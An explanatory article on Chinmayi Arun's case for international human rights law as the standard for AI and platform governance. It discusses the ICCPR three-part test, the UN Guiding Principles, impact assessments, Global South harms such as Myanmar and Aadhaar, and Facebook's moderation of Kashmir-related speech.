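# Chinmayi Arun on international human rights law as a framework for AI governance

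## Arun's work and the human rights law she relies on

Chinmayi Arun is a legal scholar at Yale Law School who studies how law should treat large technology companies. She argues that governments and companies should judge AI systems and online platforms by international human rights law, meaning the treaties, custom and interpretations that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. She does not think rules that companies write for themselves can replace it. She made that case most directly in a 2019 chapter on AI and the Global South, and her later work focuses more on AI companies' power over lawmaking.

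### Career and UN roles

Arun taught at two Indian law schools between 2010 and 2018, according to *Chinmayi Arun*, her author profile on the American law and policy site Just Security. At the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences, she started courses on the theory of regulation and on how it applies to communications, and at National Law University Delhi she taught internet governance (Hebrew University, *Prof. Arun Chinmayi*). At Delhi she also founded and directed the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre on information law and policy that opened in 2013. Lawyers in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* gave the Supreme Court a report by the centre on online intermediaries and drew on it extensively, according to National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*. In that case, the court struck down section 66A of the Information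 Technology Act, which had made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime.

Arun was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society from 2017 to 2019. According to her profile there, she is now executive director of Yale's Information Society Project, a research centre on law and information technology, and a research scholar who has taught AI law and policy.

Arun has held temporary and advisory roles at the UN. The biography printed with her *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a temporary appointment as a human rights officer working on privacy, online speech and AI. Her published biographies give neither the office she served nor the dates. Data & Society's *Scholars Council* confirms that she has also sat on advisory committees of UNESCO and of UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's data and innovation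 programme. Members of such committees do not make UN policy. The Global Pulse group advised on the governance of data and AI.

Arun joined the Global Network Initiative in 2018, judging by the date in the Initiative's *Chinmayi Arun*, and has served on its board. The Initiative brings together technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors to work out how companies should respond when governments demand censorship or user data. Membership is voluntary. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of Submissions Received in Preparation of A/HRC/38/35* (2018), the Initiative does not ask a company to break a domestic law that conflicts with human rights, but recommends that it reduce the harm and honour human rights principles as far as it can. Arun, who doubts what companies will do voluntarily, therefore has some inside experience of a voluntary scheme.

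The same UN overview lists a submission from the Centre for Communication Governance, where Arun was executive director in 2017, according to the programme of the Digital Citizen Summit. In September of that year David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression (an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council), had asked for evidence on how platforms moderate content. His overview cites the centre for the point that platform rules may amplify discrimination in "local or hyper-local" settings that companies do not understand well.

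The Centre for Communication Governance sent the Special Rapporteur another paper, on access to information in international organisations. Its *Submission to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Speech* reported that people from developing countries had trouble getting even basic information about meetings during a 2015 UN review of internet policy. Neither document names Arun. They are evidence that the institution she built took part in UN work, but not that a Special Rapporteur relied on her scholarship.

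### What the treaties require of states

Arun relies mainly on two treaties from 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects rights including expression, privacy, fair trial and equality before the law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and social security. States must respect and ensure ICCPR rights from the start, while the second covenant requires them to work towards full realisation with the resources they have and without discrimination.

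One AI project can raise issues under both covenants. Arun discusses a partnership in the Argentine province of Salta, where the Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft to predict which girls and young women were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Such a system raises questions of privacy and equal treatment under the ICCPR, and of health under the economic and social covenant. Which covenant applies depends on what the state has ratified. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified the ICCPR but only signed the economic and social covenant, and China has done the reverse.

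A state must refrain from violating rights and must protect people from violations by others. Kaye (2018) applied this point to AI in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*. Under Article 2, a state must also give people whose rights are violated a remedy: a prompt and impartial investigation, and the power to stop an ongoing violation.

Article 19 of the ICCPR draws a line between holding an opinion and expressing it. No state may restrict the holding of opinions, for any reason. Expression, which includes seeking and receiving information as well as sharing it, is open to limits, but only to limits that pass what lawyers call the three-part test:

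- **Legality.** The limit must rest on a public law, clear and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and independent judges must be able to interpret it.
- **Legitimate aim.** The state must be pursuing an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Sparing a government embarrassment is not on the list.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The measure must be the least intrusive one that will achieve the aim, and it must leave the essence of the right intact.

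A limit that fails any one of these is unlawful. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, but even those hate speech prohibitions must pass the test.

Pakistan's Electronic Crimes Act, which the UN overview describes, is a useful case for applying the test. The act lets the telecommunications regulator restrict content that "glorifies an offence or a person accused of a crime". National security is a permitted aim, so the act could meet that requirement. Legality is harder to satisfy, because a warm newspaper profile of a politician awaiting trial might count as glorifying an accused person, and no editor could know in advance whether it would. Necessity is doubtful too, because wording this broad would cover much speech that threatens nobody.

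Kaye applied the same reasoning to automated moderation. He argued that software that cannot recognize irony or cultural context will tend to restrict more speech than the aim requires. One of his examples was DeepText, an Instagram tool that treated the word "Mexican" as a slur because its training data associated the word with "illegal". His technical premise is dated, since current language models handle context far better than the filters of 2018. But the law still requires a state that orders automated removal to show that nothing milder would have worked.

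### How the Guiding Principles reach companies

Only states can join these covenants, so a person whom a company has harmed cannot bring a complaint against it before the committee that oversees the ICCPR. The law applies to companies indirectly, through each state's duty to protect people from private parties. Kaye listed several ways for a state to meet that duty, including legislation on how companies develop and use AI, conditions on what public bodies buy, training for companies, and self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules. Human rights law therefore does not rule out self-regulation, but the state remains answerable if self-regulation fails.

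Relying on states to regulate companies works badly when a state lacks the power or the will to do so. Arun gives the example of workers who label data for training AI. OpenAI used Kenyan workers, hired through the outsourcing company Sama, to label toxic content for ChatGPT at less than $2 an hour. Arun points out that if one country legislates to protect such workers, companies can move the work to a country that does not. The text of the ICCPR offers limited help because Article 2 covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how much a state such as the United States owes to workers abroad employed by an American company's contractor.

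The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are an attempt to fill this gap. Under them, states protect rights, companies respect them, and both provide remedies. They set a "global standard of expected conduct for all businesses wherever they operate", so a company should respect rights even in a country whose government does not make it do so.

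Kaye spelled out what this would mean for a company that builds or uses AI. Its leadership would publicly commit to respecting users' rights in every AI application. The company would then carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways a system is likely to harm people's rights, changing the system to prevent those harms, consulting the people affected, continuing to check after release, and accounting for any harm it does. Anyone the system harms should have an accessible way to complain and have the harm put right.

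A human rights impact assessment is a narrower study of how a particular product or policy will affect people's rights. Kaye wanted companies and governments to complete one before they develop, buy or use an AI system, with outside reviewers as well as their own staff, and to allow independent audits afterwards. Companies objected that audits would expose proprietary technology. Kaye conceded that this worry might be well founded, but he would not accept it as a reason for a vendor to withhold information about how a public agency's system works.

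The Guiding Principles are not legally binding. No court enforces them as such, and a company that ignores them breaks no treaty. They gain legal force only when a legislature writes them into a statute or a business writes them into a contract. Kaye wrote that the principles "require" these steps of companies, which is stronger than their legal status supports.

Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar, had warned him of this weakness in a 2018 submission, saying that standards of this kind usually lack the compliance mechanisms that would make them credible for regulating speech. Rikke Jørgensen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, found that internet companies took their human rights commitments to mean only protecting users from governments. A company could then resist a state's censorship order on human rights grounds without ever applying the same standard to its own deletions.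 This finding is awkward for Arun's argument because the part of human rights law that addresses companies most directly is also the part they can most easily read in their own favour.

### What UN bodies can and cannot do

There is no world court of human rights where a user could sue a platform or an AI developer. The UN has bodies that investigate abuses, interpret treaties and publicise their findings. Arun's position depends on these bodies more than it might seem to, because treaties drafted in 1966 don't mention algorithms, and someone has to work out how they apply to new systems.

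Special Rapporteurs do part of that work. The post on freedom of expression dates from 1993, and its holders have sent thousands of communications to governments alongside their annual reports, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN civil society welcomes Irene Khan as new Special Rapporteur*. A Rapporteur can ask a government to explain an arrest or a draft law and can publish the exchange, but the government is free not to reply.

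Treaty bodies are committees of experts, each attached to one treaty. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the ICCPR, reviews states' reports and publishes general comments on how to read the text. It also decides complaints from individuals, though only against states that have accepted the procedure. It cannot force a state to comply, so its decisions matter mainly as interpretations of the treaty. In a 2003 case against South Korea, the Committee found that coercive "inducements of preferential treatment" can interfere with a person's freedom to hold opinions. Fifteen years later, Kaye drew on that finding when he asked whether AI systems that select what people read might ever do the same. He left the question open because case law was lacking. The committee on racial discrimination addressed AI more directly in a 2020 recommendation on racial profiling by police, which Geneva Internet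 Platform's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises.

The High Commissioner for Human Rights heads the UN's human rights staff. In 2021 the office called for a ban on AI applications that are incompatible with human rights law, and for a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. The High Commissioner had no power to impose a ban. The office also recommended due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, according to *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*, a profile by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

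Kaye's 2018 report to the General Assembly examined how AI affected existing rights, one at a time. He found that AI made the right to a remedy hard to exercise, because people rarely know that an algorithm has made a decision about them, experts may be unable to explain the decision, and companies had begun to automate the handling of complaints as well. He wrote that companies' enthusiasm for ethics codes often implied resistance to regulation based on human rights. He thought such codes could help with hard cases but could not replace rights that bind every state. He noted that a British parliamentary committee had produced a 200-page report on AI without mentioning human rights once. He leaned towards rules for particular sectors over a general AI law, which he thought might not suit such a fast-moving field.

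His successor, Irene Khan, presented her final report to the Human Rights Council on 17 June 2026. BSS's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026) quotes her as telling the Council that freedom of expression had been "privatised, monetised, manipulated, and unlawfully restricted". She criticised governments that misuse security laws and surveillance, and the small number of platforms and AI companies that control much of the world's information. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* reports that she restated the three-part test and asked for independent regulation and greater corporate transparency.

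Khan also wanted effective due diligence requirements for technology companies, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. Kaye had mostly described due diligence as something companies should do under the Guiding Principles, so Khan's proposal gives states more responsibility for making companies do it. She argued that no new rights were needed because existing human rights standards were an adequate legal foundation, but that the political commitment to hold companies to them was missing. In the spring, the Council passed a resolution extending the Special Rapporteur's mandate for three more years, with a report due each year.

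## The case for human rights law as the minimum standard for AI

Arun made her fullest case for applying human rights law to AI in *AI and the Global South* (2019), a chapter she wrote in June 2019 for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Oxford University Press, 2020). Most of the chapter is about whom AI harms and how. Judging by the handbook's index, international human rights law takes up about three pages near the end, which also mention Kaye's work as Special Rapporteur. The legal part is therefore more a direction for others to follow than a detailed scheme.

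### Many Souths

The term "Global South" is historically linked to "Third World", and it used to mean countries with a colonial past and similar development goals. Arun follows scholars who have widened it to include marginalised and disenfranchised people, so she writes of "Souths". Victoria Heath (2020), in a summary also titled *AI and the Global South*, explains that refugees in Europe and North America belong to a South in this sense, while the rich and powerful in India, Mexico or China may not. Arun thinks that elites in many Southern countries care more about protecting markets than about protecting citizens. Governments in countries such as India hire mainly Western technology companies to run public services, and these companies collect people's data with little oversight.

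This definition is based on power instead of geography. Carnegie Endowment (2024) adopted a similar one under the name "Global Majority", on the ground that many of AI's harms come from imbalances of power and so reach marginalised communities in rich countries too. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term* (2025), Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners, whose definitions of "Global South" ranged from geographic regions to places with colonial legacies. Arun's definition is also hard to reconcile with treaties that bind states, because a South made up of refugees scattered over a dozen countries has no government to represent it at the UN.

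Arun wants designers to start from a society's needs, history, culture and economy. Her introduction draws on the Indian architect Charles Correa to make a comparison with buildings. A house that suits a cold climate can be miserable in a hot one.

Local history is not always a safe guide, though. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) describes AI in India as built on hierarchies of caste and gender, and raises the question of whether a community-led approach would automatically oppose caste. It might not, because developers could consult a village council, build exactly what it asked for, and leave out the families the council has always excluded. Human rights law guards against this by requiring equality whatever the local custom. It also leaves some room for context. Kate Jones, writing in 2023 for the British think tank Chatham House, points out that governments have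 some discretion over how they implement many rights, but none over the bans on torture and slavery.

### Four routes to harm

Arun gives four examples, and the harm reaches people by a different route in each.

In Myanmar, the army killed and expelled members of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and much of the hatred against them spread on Facebook. Anna Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, cites a UN investigation that found the company had played a "determining role" in stirring up that hatred (Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*). Arun classes the case as exploitation from North to South, in which a company designs a product in one society and exports it to another, where it does damage. She also discusses Free Basics, Facebook's programme of free but limited internet access. People who came online through it might see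 little of the internet beyond Facebook.

India's Aadhaar database, which uses biometric data to identify residents, is a case of a country's own elite causing harm. The software billionaire Nandan Nilekani helped create it. According to Heath, the system has shut people out of local welfare, and the authorities have used it to track undocumented migrant workers for deportation. In *Reframing Impact AI for Development*, Ramanathan (2026) argues that promoters sell such technology in the name of the poor while the profits go to private companies. She connects it to older Indian conflicts over land, water and minerals, in which people resisted losing the land they lived on and business interests then offered data as a way around the impasse.

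In Europe, governments and humanitarian agencies collect biometric data from refugees and asylum seekers, sometimes through facial recognition. Some mean well, but a person who needs asylum or food can hardly refuse a scan, and the record may expose them to surveillance later. Human rights law is hard to apply to UN agencies because they are not parties to the covenants and usually have immunity in national courts.

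China's sales of surveillance technology to Ethiopia and Zimbabwe resemble the Myanmar case, except that the exporter is also a Southern country. The governments that buy the technology use it to watch their own citizens.

Facebook endangered the Rohingya and Aadhaar caused poor people to lose welfare, but neither harm was intended. A government that buys surveillance equipment to control its population intends that result. This difference matters a good deal for the remedies Arun proposes.

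### From the cases to a legal threshold

Arun's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems damage interests that human rights law protects.
2. The damage is worst where institutions are too weak to protect people.
3. Human rights law already supplies an agreed threshold for how governments and companies may treat people.
4. Governments and designers must therefore meet that threshold, and should use human rights impact assessments and public consultation to do so.

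The rights among the chapter's keywords are privacy, equality, social security and work, so Arun's argument draws on both covenants. Her cases fit this list fairly well. A face scan in a refugee camp concerns privacy, and a refused welfare payment concerns social security. The Myanmar case goes beyond the list because the gravest harm there was loss of life.

It is easy to accept that these systems damage protected interests, but less certain how far AI is to blame. Aadhaar is mainly a database, and a family can lose a benefit because an official insists on seeing an Aadhaar number, with no machine learning involved. The cases support a claim about powerful institutions and all the data systems they run, not just AI.

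All four cases ended in harm, so they provide no comparison for testing the claim about weak institutions. Su describes two cases that help. When Arkansas used an algorithm to cut care for severely disabled people, some went for hours without food, toilets or medicine, and a court stopped the state from using the algorithm. A British court ruled that a police force's use of facial recognition had violated human rights and data protection law, though it did not ban the technology. In both places the system did harm, but good institutions limited how long it lasted, because people had somewhere to take a complaint and a judge who could act on it.

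The refugee case complicates this, because Europe has some of the strongest human rights courts in the world and refugees there are still vulnerable. A court is of little use to someone who has no lawyer or fears deportation, so access matters as well as the quality of institutions. Arun's definition also risks being circular. If a "South" is by definition a group of people who suffer oppression, it is no surprise that Southern populations are badly protected. The claim is informative only if it specifies which protection is missing and why.

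### How much human rights law settles

Arun writes that human rights law "offers a standard and a threshold" for debates about AI. Su gives three reasons to think it can do this.

Human rights law gives contested words a more definite meaning. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, and "fair" AI in an ethics code could mean any of them. Courts, treaty bodies and campaigners have argued for decades over what equality and non-discrimination require, and this has narrowed what those terms can mean.

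A second advantage of human rights law is that many states already share its rules. Governments that want to lead in AI have little incentive to agree on common rules, and companies can exploit the differences between national laws. Human rights institutions could also give a hearing to people whom the writers of ethics codes have left out. A study of such codes found that African and Latin American countries were not represented.

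Su's last reason is accountability. Human rights law addresses companies as well as states, though companies only through the UN Guiding Principles, and it has bodies that can investigate.

Jones defends the law more strongly, mainly by comparing it with ethics. Every state is party to at least some of the core human rights treaties, but there is no international agreement on what AI ethics entails. Ethics codes differ in substance and wording, and no court orders a remedy for breaking one. Yet many sets of AI principles omit human rights, and only about 15 per cent of those that mention them use them as a framework, according to Chatham House.

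Jones answers the objection that human rights are too vague to guide engineers by arguing that the law has a tested method for weighing interests against each other. Her example is facial recognition. Some campaigners say that it always violates human rights, but Jones thinks the law would allow a properly limited system where there are good safety or security reasons for using it. This makes the minimum standard more usable, but it also means that human rights law will permit some systems that the Southern populations Arun writes about have reason to fear.

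Lottie Lane, who teaches international law at the University of Groningen, finds much less clarity on what companies have to do. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2022), Lane reviewed 99 laws, guidelines and strategies that bear on AI. Many stated that human rights apply to AI, but few set out specific duties for the businesses that build it. The Guiding Principles cover every industry, so they offer AI developers only general advice. Some ethics documents were more detailed than the human rights ones on matters such as transparency and accountability.

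Lane also found that the legally binding instruments dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection. That is a serious gap for Arun, whose chapter also covers social security and work. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI and Global Development* similarly criticizes proposals such as the Council of Europe's draft AI convention for often saying little about economic and social rights. Lane's count is dated because her survey stops in June 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act.

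Jones and Lane disagree less than it might seem. Jones asks whether human rights law is clearer than ethics, and Lane asks whether it is clear enough for a company to know when it has broken a rule. It is probably clearer than ethics, but often not clear enough for that. Jones calls human rights "necessary but not sufficient" and would add other rules. Her position is close to Arun's idea of a threshold, though a company has to know where the threshold is to meet it.

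Some critics doubt that this minimum standard is shared. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) concedes that the origins of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are contested, but defends a cross-cultural set of rights as a foundation for AI. Su answers the charge that these rights are a Western imposition by pointing to the regional and domestic courts that have adapted them to local conditions.

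The BehanBox piece suggests that India rely instead on the rule of law and the values of its own constitution. Indian courts enforce the constitution directly, and the Supreme Court relied on it when it struck down section 66A. An Indian citizen may well get further with a constitutional claim than with a treaty. But the constitution can't do much for a refugee in Greece or an Ethiopian under surveillance, and Arun wants a standard that covers them too.

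### Impact assessments and public consultation

Arun's main practical proposal is to require governments and companies to carry out human rights impact assessments and public consultations, both when designing and deploying a new system and when taking an existing one into a new market. Facebook's expansion into Myanmar is a clear example of the second case. A serious study beforehand could have examined who was likely to use the platform to spread hatred, who would be in danger, and whether the company had enough staff who could read the local languages.

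Facebook commissioned an assessment after the violence. According to Su, the assessment concluded that the company had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm in the country. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal found that the assessment had failed to properly examine the most important effects of Facebook's presence. They recommended that future assessments analyse both the technology and the society around it.

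Su uses the episode to illustrate what she calls co-optation. A company can choose the auditor, satisfy a list of indicators, and then use the paperwork to defend itself when someone complains of harm. In effect, it regulates itself under the name of human rights. She also gives an example from mining. In 2015, an auditor assessed a mine in Eritrea belonging to the Canadian company Nevsun and judged the risk of child labour there to be "remote". Eritrean workers were meanwhile alleging torture, and in 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed them to sue Nevsun in Canada.

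Su also objects that assessments tend to skip the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. An assessor with the power to reject a system could ask that question first, but a company has little reason to hire one. Arun proposes making assessments mandatory, which is better than leaving them to goodwill. The proposal would be stronger with independent assessors, published results and a regulator able to stop a launch.

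Public consultation can also leave people out. WACC's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* describes how women, minorities, workers and indigenous communities are largely excluded from decisions about AI, partly because those in charge treat it as a technical subject for experts. A ministry could publish a long document in English, receive comments from companies and universities, and report that it had consulted the public. By Arun's definition, it would have heard from the elite and missed the South. She seems aware of this, since she asks for ways of engaging that include and empower Southern populations, but she states this as an aim without specifying a procedure.

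Assessments and consultations do little when the harm is intended. An assessment might have shown Indian officials that their system was cutting off people entitled to welfare, and they might have fixed it. But a government that buys surveillance technology to control its critics already knows how it will harm them, so it has no reason to commission an honest study or consult them. Export limits would probably do more in such cases because they restrict the seller.

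### People who cannot reach a remedy

Arun writes in her abstract that the risks of AI can be worse for vulnerable populations, "especially those without access to human rights law or institutional remedies". This is a difficulty for her argument, because if the people most at risk cannot use human rights law, it is not obvious why that law should be the answer.

Arun's cases show how hard international human rights law can be to enforce. Myanmar has not joined the ICCPR. India, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe have, but none has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Ethiopians and Zimbabweans can go to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, but governments often ignore its decisions. Of the people in her cases, only the refugees in Europe have an international court whose judgments bind the state concerned, and they may struggle to reach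 it. Su writes that international enforcement is "nonexistent" beyond the power to stigmatise, although regional systems such as Europe's may do better.

Access is unequal within countries too. Su cites studies finding that court enforcement of social rights in the Global South has tended to benefit middle- and upper-class people more than the poor. Even when a claimant wins back a benefit, the system that removed it may not change.

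Arun's proposals partly address this. Assessment and consultation happen before the harm, so they could protect people who would never get to court. They make the company or ministry responsible for looking for problems, instead of waiting for a migrant worker to find a lawyer. Campaigners can also use the language of the law where no court will hear a case. Ramanathan recalls that Indian movements against displacement forced changes in the law, so that the state could no longer simply take the land it wanted.

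But where institutions are weak, the government that would have to impose the duty to assess and consult is usually the same one that failed to protect people. The two measures also don't provide compensation, legal aid or a place to complain after the damage has happened. Victims can get around a weak or hostile state by suing the company in its home country, as in the Nevsun case. That takes money, foreign lawyers and a court willing to hear the claim, and it doesn't help against a government. By 2024 Arun was arguing that if AI's harms come from its global political economy, local action may not be enough and coordinated global action may be necessary.

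## Free expression standards and the rules of private platforms

Before she turned to AI, Arun studied how social media companies decide what people may say. She faced the same legal difficulty there, which was how to hold private companies to treaties that bind states. *Making Choices* (Arun 2018) treats platforms' power over speech as a new form of governance. The paper began as a 2018 draft and was published in 2021 in *Regardless of Frontiers*, a Columbia University Press collection on freedom of expression.

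### Rules that the software enforces

A government that bans a slogan has to catch the people who use it and prove its case in court, while a social media company can stop the post from appearing. Arun writes that a platform's architecture, or design, determines how users can answer an argument, share a photograph or report abuse. The company's algorithms then block some posts entirely and hide others in certain countries. Other posts stay online but rank so low that hardly anyone sees them, and the users who wrote them may never find out.

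Barrie Sander's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020) describes two such systems. PhotoDNA compares images with a database of known child abuse pictures and blocks any match before it goes online. Facebook has also used machine learning to score posts for likely support of ISIS or al-Qaeda. The software removed a post automatically when its confidence was high enough to suggest that its decision would be better than a person's, and human moderators checked the rest, starting with the highest scores. Few people would object to PhotoDNA. Facebook's system requires more judgment, and Arun's examples show how such judgments can go wrong. Platforms had censored activists' demands for independent states as hate speech or terrorist content, yet they let heads of state post ideas that were blocked when ordinary people expressed them.

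Arun's claim that users had no appeal against rules enforced in this way is now too strong. Facebook opened its first appeals process for wrongly removed posts around the time of her draft, according to *Applying International Human Rights Law for Use by Facebook*, an essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s online bulletin. But appealing a removal doesn't help users whose posts are still online but hard to find.

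Arun's main worry is that platforms often adopt local norms that violate the international standard on free expression. A blatantly illegitimate rule may cause an uproar, she writes, but quiet choices of this kind are common. The usual complaint is that an American company imposes its values on everyone else, whereas hers is that the company defers too much to local norms. Her worry also qualifies her later advice that AI designers should start from a society's own history and culture, since some local norms would have to yield to the international standard.

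### Two ways of following local law

Arun explained how this deference works in The Markup's *Defending Freedom of Expression* (2021), an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin. Sometimes a government sends a written order, which the company obeys or challenges. The public may learn of these orders through the company's transparency reports or through Lumen, an online archive of takedown requests. In other cases, the company classifies certain content as illegal in a country under an internal policy, and its moderators act without any order. The public does not see these policies, and companies' appeals systems for their own content rules do not cover them.

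Internal policies can also misstate the law. In 2018 the *New York Times* obtained Facebook's guidelines for moderators, and Arun found mistakes in the part on India. According to one slide, any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law. Arun told the *Times* that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only in certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence (Berkman Klein Center, *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, 2018).

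Her distinction is less clear than it was in 2021. Indian officials now send takedown notices to platforms through a government system called the Sahyog Portal. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects that most of these notices leave users uninformed and without a meaningful way to challenge them. It also objects that the portal lacks the safeguards in India's older procedure for blocking orders. A written notice can therefore be almost as hidden from the user as an internal policy. Even with an ordinary order, the company usually decides whether to challenge it.

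Arun thought that large technology companies ought to be regulated, but she objected to how the Indian government was doing it. She complained that the government was directly controlling politically sensitive speech instead of setting up an independent regulator. New rules in 2021 required platforms to comply with official takedown requests, and three UN Special Rapporteurs wrote to India that the rules did not appear to meet international standards on privacy and expression. India also insisted that Twitter appoint a local employee who would answer to the government. A company is less likely to resist an order when its staff may go to prison for it. Arun called this "the hostage problem", a phrase she took from Nicole Wong, a former lawyer for Google and Twitter. She advised companies not to appoint local staff in states that tend to press them to restrict rights.

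Arun was just as unwilling to leave free expression to the companies. Twitter had resisted some orders to silence posts about the Indian farmers' protests, and WhatsApp was suing the government over rules that it said would break encryption. She welcomed this resistance but thought it unreliable, because India was one of the companies' biggest markets and they feared a ban. "We cannot treat the companies as harbingers of freedom," she said. She also worried that the court battles might produce case law that let companies decide how to handle speech.

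An independent regulator would answer both objections, but a government that jails its critics has little reason to create one. Arun admitted there were "no easy answers". She criticizes both sides more convincingly than she explains how a country like India would move to a better system.

### Lawful speech about Kashmir

Arun repeatedly uses the disputed region of Kashmir as an example. One slide in the guidelines obtained by the *New York Times* stated that Indian law prohibits calls for an independent Kashmir and told moderators to "look out for" the phrase "Free Kashmir". The slogan is legal, according to the newspaper's account in The Kashmir Monitor's *Look out for phrase 'free Kashmir'*. *The Indian Express* reported on a related document with 20 markers of "locally illegal" content. Reviewers used them to flag posts without the user's knowledge or any police input, according to Scroll.in's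 *Facebook asks moderators in India to track posts about Kashmir, deities, tricolour*. The Quint's *How Facebook Moderates India-Specific 'Locally Illegal' Content* quotes the document's definition of such content, which "doesn't violate Facebook policy" but carries a legal risk or might get Facebook blocked.

Facebook said it did not block such content without a valid government request, and the documents show only that reviewers flagged posts. To illustrate the ICCPR's three-part test with an example that is not part of Arun's own analysis, suppose that a reviewer follows the list and, with no order from anyone, hides a peaceful "Free Kashmir" post from users in India. Under the test, the answer is fairly clear.

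The policy fails the legality requirement. It is in an internal document, so users cannot know about it, and it enforces a ban that does not exist in Indian law. It also depends partly on how actively the government is pursuing enforcement, so the same words could be allowed one month and hidden the next. Publishing the policy would end the secrecy but would not fix the other two problems.

Facebook might cite national security or public order as its legitimate aim. Sander, following David Kaye, argues that companies are badly placed to judge either one and should rely on them only when a state has issued a legal order, which must itself pass the test. There is no order here. Avoiding a block is a commercial aim, which is not on the treaty's list. Facebook could better argue that hiding a few posts protects the rights of others, because a block would silence all its Indian users. India banned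 TikTok in 2020, so the fear of a block has some basis. This argument may be enough to meet the second requirement.

Removing posts because they contain a listed slogan would probably fail the necessity test. The UN Human Rights Committee requires "a direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat, and the presence of a listed phrase doesn't show one. The list would catch a photograph of a march, a historian's essay and a post that quotes the slogan in order to reject it. Arun points out that hate speech tends to lead to violence only in particular conditions, for example when people feel insecure and local leaders tacitly approve. A peaceful slogan has an even weaker connection to violence. Facebook also has less restrictive options. It could wait for a written order, challenge a weak one, tell the user, and remove only posts that incite violence. Hiding the post only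 in India is less restrictive than deleting it everywhere, but it still blocks the audience a Kashmiri activist mostly wants to reach.

Local conditions could justify a narrower limit. Sander cites a South Korean case in which the Committee accepted that a state might briefly ban the publication of opinion polls before an election, partly because of the country's recent history of political manipulation. By the same reasoning, a brief limit on particular posts during an outbreak of violence might pass the test, but permanent monitoring for two words would not.

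The policy fails, but it is hard to say who is accountable for it. The Indian government can say that it ordered nothing, and Facebook is not a party to the treaty. India has a duty to protect its people from a company that removes too many posts, but Facebook is removing them because it fears the Indian government.

### The Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts, and the Board began work in late 2020. Laurence Helfer and Molly Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, describe the Board as a group of about two dozen experts, funded through a trust that Meta set up. The Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, but its policy advice is not binding. It has no authority over content ranking, and it was deciding only 12 to 16 cases a year when Helfer and Land wrote.

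In a 2019 article for Scroll.in, Arun and Agustina Del Campo, who directs a free expression centre at the University of Palermo in Argentina, called the Board a "starting point". They liked that outsiders would review Facebook's decisions and that users would get reasons. They expected the Board to help with cases like Facebook's removal of the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, which the company had treated as child nudity. But the Board could not review posts that Facebook removed to comply with local law, so it could not intervene if Facebook wrongly decided that Indian law required it to silence calls for Kashmiri self-determination.

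A later case shows the effect of this exclusion. A user shared a post alleging that India's ruling party and an allied Hindu nationalist organisation mistreated minorities. Facebook removed it under its own rules, so the Oversight Board could hear the case. The Board criticised the mistakes in Facebook's review and the lack of an effective appeal. If Facebook had labelled the post "locally illegal" instead, the user would probably have had no hearing, which gives a nervous company a reason to use that label.

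In *The Facebook Oversight Board*, an essay for Just Security, Arun (2020) called the Board "a self-regulatory body with global impact, not a public institution", although Mark Zuckerberg had compared it to a supreme court. She still thought it might be the most interesting development in social media self-regulation since Google began publishing transparency reports in 2010, partly because it had to seem legitimate to people around the world with different beliefs.

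In *Facebook's Faces*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, Arun (2022) examines how Facebook works internally. She begins with the company's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, which the Oversight Board upheld in 2021 while objecting that Facebook had set no end date. Arun argues that Facebook is "not a monolith" because its teams pursue different goals and deal with different ministries, scholars and campaign groups, and its staff vary in their sympathies and power. A team that wants good relations with a ruling party may therefore be working against colleagues who want to remove that party's hate speech.

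States and publics also differ in how much influence they have over Facebook. The company has more reason to listen to the US government than to the government of a small country, and some groups of users have hardly any influence. Arun argues that weak groups can gain influence by allying with powerful states or with what she calls strong publics, according to *Facebook's Faces* (2022), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of her talk on the essay. If Facebook is careless towards a weak group, it can then damage its relations with that group's stronger allies. Myanmar fits this account, since the Rohingya had no leverage of their own, but the company's failure there hurt its reputation in the West.

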